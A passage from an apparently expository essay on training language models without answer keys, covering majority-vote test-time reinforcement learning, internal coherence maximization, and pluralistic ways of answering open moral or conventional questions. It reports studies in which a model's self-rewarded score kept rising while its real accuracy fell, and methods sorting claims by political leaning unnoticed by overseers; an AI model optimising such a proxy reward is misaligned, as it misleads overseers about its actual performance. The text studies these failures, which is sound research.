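*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this kind of training under the name test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the same questions it has to answer, without an answer key. It writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of those answers, and each gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

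All four main benchmarks had objective answers, so none tested preferences. Three consisted of mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500) and one, GPQA-Diamond, of graduate-level science questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model now far behind the frontier, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average, but its score on the science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On MATH-500 it did nearly as well as when it trained on the real answers.

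The method worked even where the majority was usually wrong. On AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem, all wrong, and the most common answer appears twice. Those two attempts wrongly earn a reward, but the other eight correctly earn nothing, so 80% of the rewards are right.

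This depends on errors being scattered, as does the original argument from agreement. The untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions. But on the question about a partner's messages, majority reward counts 40% of the answers as errors even though nothing shows they are wrong.

Zuo and colleagues say the method fails if the model has too little prior knowledge of the task. When they divided MATH-500 by difficulty, a smaller model gained 45.4 percentage points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest.

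He et al., who include several members of the TTRL team, later trained a small model for longer on a large set of mathematics problems. At first it kept up with a model trained with the answer key, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Nearly all the settings they tried eventually caused this decline, and the most stable ones only delayed it to about 1,000 steps. The researchers noticed the decline because they could check the answers, but on a moral question they would have seen only the rising reward.

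They also proved that if the majority answer stays the same throughout training, the model becomes certain of it. This seems to conflict with the TTRL results, where one model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy. One explanation is that training on one question also changes the answers to others. In one experiment, He and colleagues rewarded a model for confidence on six problems it mostly got wrong, and it learned to solve two problems outside the training set.

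*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for errors that many questions in a batch share. Errors that differ from question to question tend to cancel out, but shared errors don't. Models seem likely to lean the same way across many moral questions. Those that Russo and colleagues tested often defaulted to "acceptable", and rewarding the majority answer would reinforce that lean on many dilemmas.

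Several proposed fixes work only on answers that can be checked. JURY-RL tests the majority's answer with formal proofs, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools. Neither could test an answer about a partner's messages. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives a positive reward only when the consensus is strong. That might preserve a 60–40 split, but it wouldn't help with a question where the model nearly always adopts the same default reading, such as the one about Germany's World Cups.

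### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method that rewards a different kind of agreement, among one model's judgements of many different claims. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) looks for a set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions.

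Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the labels' log probabilities, weighted by α. The second term penalises contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

Suppose the claims are about whether honesty is more harmless than lying, and whether writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. Labels that favour honesty and correct code score well because the idea of harmlessness predicts both. Labels that favour honesty and cheating don't contradict each other, but each is harder to predict from the other.

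The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the other labels.
2. Fix any contradictions this causes.
3. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels. They compared this with fine-tuning on labels from the answer key or, for one task, from individual crowdworkers:

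| Task | What settles the answer | Accuracy with supplied labels | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | Mathematics | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | Facts | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | The authors' own reports | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | The majority of four people | 65.5% (crowdworkers) | 68.0% |

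The last task is a matter of preference. At 68%, ICM predicted the majority's choice slightly better than training on individual crowdworkers' labels did, but the majority may not have chosen the better response.

The researchers also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and coding. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so on matters of preference the result may partly reflect preferences shared by two models from the same company.

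Wen and colleagues designed a task to make ICM fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the method can't bring out a concept unless it is already *salient* to the model, meaning the model readily uses it to sort examples.

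*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses ICM and debate between models as ways of finding answers that are jointly likely according to the pretrained model. If facts don't constrain the answers, that model's existing preferences will. So when a question has no single right answer, ICM would probably find the standard the model already favours.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral judgements. With each of four models, ICM labelled at least 81% of one collection correctly. On ETHICS, it raised one model's accuracy on everyday morality from 67% to 96%, but the same model reached only 60% on comparisons of welfare. Alizadeh and colleagues take the results as evidence of latent moral reasoning. A more cautious reading is that the models could predict what most annotators would say. The answer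 keys came from crowdworkers, and ETHICS excluded ambiguous items, so questions that divide people were largely missing.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) included such questions in their tests for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several probes and a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, but not ICM itself. When they asked whether public statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They also mixed mathematics with claims typical of liberals or conservatives. An ideal method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims middling scores, but every method was about as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that an overseer with no answer key might never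 notice such failures.

### Five other ways to answer

An overseer who suspects that a question has no single right answer can leave it out of agreement training. Users still need a response, though, and the best one depends on why they asked:

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which reading they mean | The person has one meaning in mind and can reply | "Men's or women's World Cups?" |
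| Answer by a named standard | The person has a standard or can choose one | "Does this code meet the bank's rules?" |
| Give the range of defensible answers | The person has to make up their own mind | Whether to read a partner's messages |
| Match a population's answers | Someone wants to know what a group thinks | A trial run of an opinion survey |
| Leave the decision to people | Many people have to live with one answer | How much risk a hospital accepts |

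Asking a clarifying question takes the user's time. If nine in ten people who ask how many World Cups Germany has won mean the men's team, asking which team they mean is worthwhile only when a wrong guess would do more than ten times as much harm as the interruption. Otherwise the model can answer "Four, counting the men's team", and anyone who meant the women's team can correct it.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a model can serve people with different values. They correspond to the middle three rows of the table:

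- A *steerable* model faithfully answers from whatever perspective someone specifies.
- An *Overton pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

### Answering by a named standard

Steering a model is a form of indexing, and it can make agreement useful for training again. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to label which of two responses better follows a written constitution. They add that people must still check that the model interprets the constitution as intended.

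Checking the model's verdicts isn't enough. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models followed the policies of different organisations. In one field, models made about equally accurate decisions even though they differed widely in how closely they followed a policy's reasoning. A bank that looked only at past decisions might therefore choose a model that would depart from the bank's policy in a new kind of case.

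Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad labels encourage stereotypes. If a model is asked to answer a dilemma as a utilitarian, there may be only one faithful answer, but if it is asked to answer as a Brazilian, there are many, because Brazilians disagree with each other.

### Giving a range

A list of views can leave out defensible ones or include indefensible ones. Suppose a question has five defensible views, and a model lists four of them plus two indefensible ones. The list covers 80% of the defensible views, but a third of its entries are indefensible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore says that tests should measure validity as well as coverage, and should record who supplied the views and who judged them.

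Recent tests of whether a response covers the range of views on a question take those views from people. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which collects opinions from real discussions, groups similar ones, and uses a model to judge which groups a response covers. Asking a panel of models to supply the views would be risky, because they may all omit the same ones. *POW* (2025) found that models rarely expressed extreme authoritarian or right-liberal positions, although some companies' models expressed a wider range of positions than others'. Developers can also train models to cover a range of views, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) did with a single small model.

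### Matching a population

Majority reward is particularly bad at making a model's answers match a population's. If 60% of people answer "yes", the model in the first example matched that split before training and was 38 points away from it afterward.

Rewarding the model for matching real people one at a time wouldn't teach it to reproduce the spread of their answers. If 60% of people answer "yes", a model that always answers "yes" matches 60% of them, while one that answers "yes" 60% of the time matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The reward has to be based on the whole spread of answers, or the model has to be asked to state the percentages.

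Ordinary assistant training also tends to make the distribution of a model's answers less like that of people's answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to an international opinion survey before and after such training, using a distance measure where 0 means identical distributions. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. For GPT-3 it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42, and on a personality questionnaire GPT-3's answers moved closer to people's.

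Later results are mostly similar. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-trained models were further from the target distributions on every task. Its own training method beat the original pretrained models in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), later training moved the open model OLMo closer to answers in the World Values Survey but further from those in two other collections. Adjusting the answers with some real survey data gave more consistent results. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) reports a method that needs up to 69% less real data.

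A model whose answers closely match the spread of public opinion is useful to a pollster but not to someone who wants advice. If the model answered the question about a partner's messages in proportion to public opinion, the advice each person got would depend on chance.

### Leaving the decision to people

Sometimes a group needs one answer even though its members disagree. Sorensen and colleagues propose tests that use a jury of people chosen to represent a population. Each juror's ratings stay separate until an explicit rule combines them.

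The rule for combining jurors' ratings can change which policy wins. Suppose three jurors rate one policy 9, 9 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 5. The first has the higher average, 6.3 against 5. The second wins if only the worst-off juror's rating counts, and it also has the higher geometric mean, 5 against 4.3. Data about the jurors can't settle which rule is fair, so somebody has to choose the rule and take responsibility for it.

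Models can help such a group without deciding for it. Sorensen and colleagues mention a model that DeepMind trained to draft consensus statements, which people preferred to statements individuals wrote. They also mention Twitter's Community Notes, which looks for agreement between users who usually disagree. Such agreement is better evidence of what a divided public can accept than agreement among similar models is.

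A hospital could use a model to estimate the risks and draft the options, but a named committee should set the limit, publish its reasons and hear objections. This process is slow, so it suits rules that apply to many cases rather than everyday requests.

### Defaults on purpose

For conventional questions, majority reward can do what people want. Suppose two AI agents are arranging a meeting on 03/04/2026. Each reads the date as 4 March with probability 0.6 and as 3 April with probability 0.4, so they choose the same date only 52% of the time. After five rounds of the training in the first example, they would agree 96% of the time, and far fewer meetings would go wrong, even though neither reading would be more correct than before.

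This is the case for choosing defaults deliberately. A predictable default saves people from specifying everything, and they can plan around it if it is published. It should also match what people expect, because models can coordinate well with one another but badly with people, as Aharon and colleagues found.

The case against a shared default is that it is rarely neutral between groups that already have their own. Reading 03/04 as 4 March suits Americans, but Europeans read it as 3 April. Studies cited by Sorensen and colleagues found that many models' perspectives skewed male, White, American, liberal and wealthy, so the defaults that emerge on their own may favour people who are already well served. A default also tends to last, because changing it after people have adapted is disruptive even for those who never liked it.

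The coordination argument is much weaker for values and taste. Couples don't all need the same view about reading each other's messages, and nobody benefits if every poem compares time to a river. When people need a common rule, such as an age of adulthood, they need a fair way to choose it, and training a model to be consistent doesn't provide one.

Often the model can avoid imposing a default. It can write "3 April 2026", or use the local format and let people change it.

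### When a factual question looks like a matter of opinion

Methods for handling open questions can damage answers to closed ones. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that giving a range of answers can create false balance. Their definitions make this worse, because an answer counts as reasonable if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, so it would qualify alongside Harrisburg, the correct answer. A model that matched the public's answers would give the wrong capital to most people who asked.

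One remedy they suggest is to state how much support each answer has, though they note that models do this poorly. A model would also have to distinguish evidence for an answer from its popularity, since many people choose Philadelphia without good evidence for it.

Interested parties can also exploit the confusion between factual questions and questions with no single right answer. A company that sells a harmful product would gain if models described its effects as a matter of perspective. Whether the product causes cancer is a factual question, even if whether to ban it isn't. A good answer states the evidence on cancer before giving the range of views on a ban.

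In the earlier example of a filter, 70 of the 310 flagged questions had one right answer. Leaving all 310 out of agreement training would do little harm. But if the overseer answered all of them with a range of opinions, the people who asked those 70 wouldn't be told the right answer. A flag should therefore lead to a search for evidence before anyone decides that the question is open.
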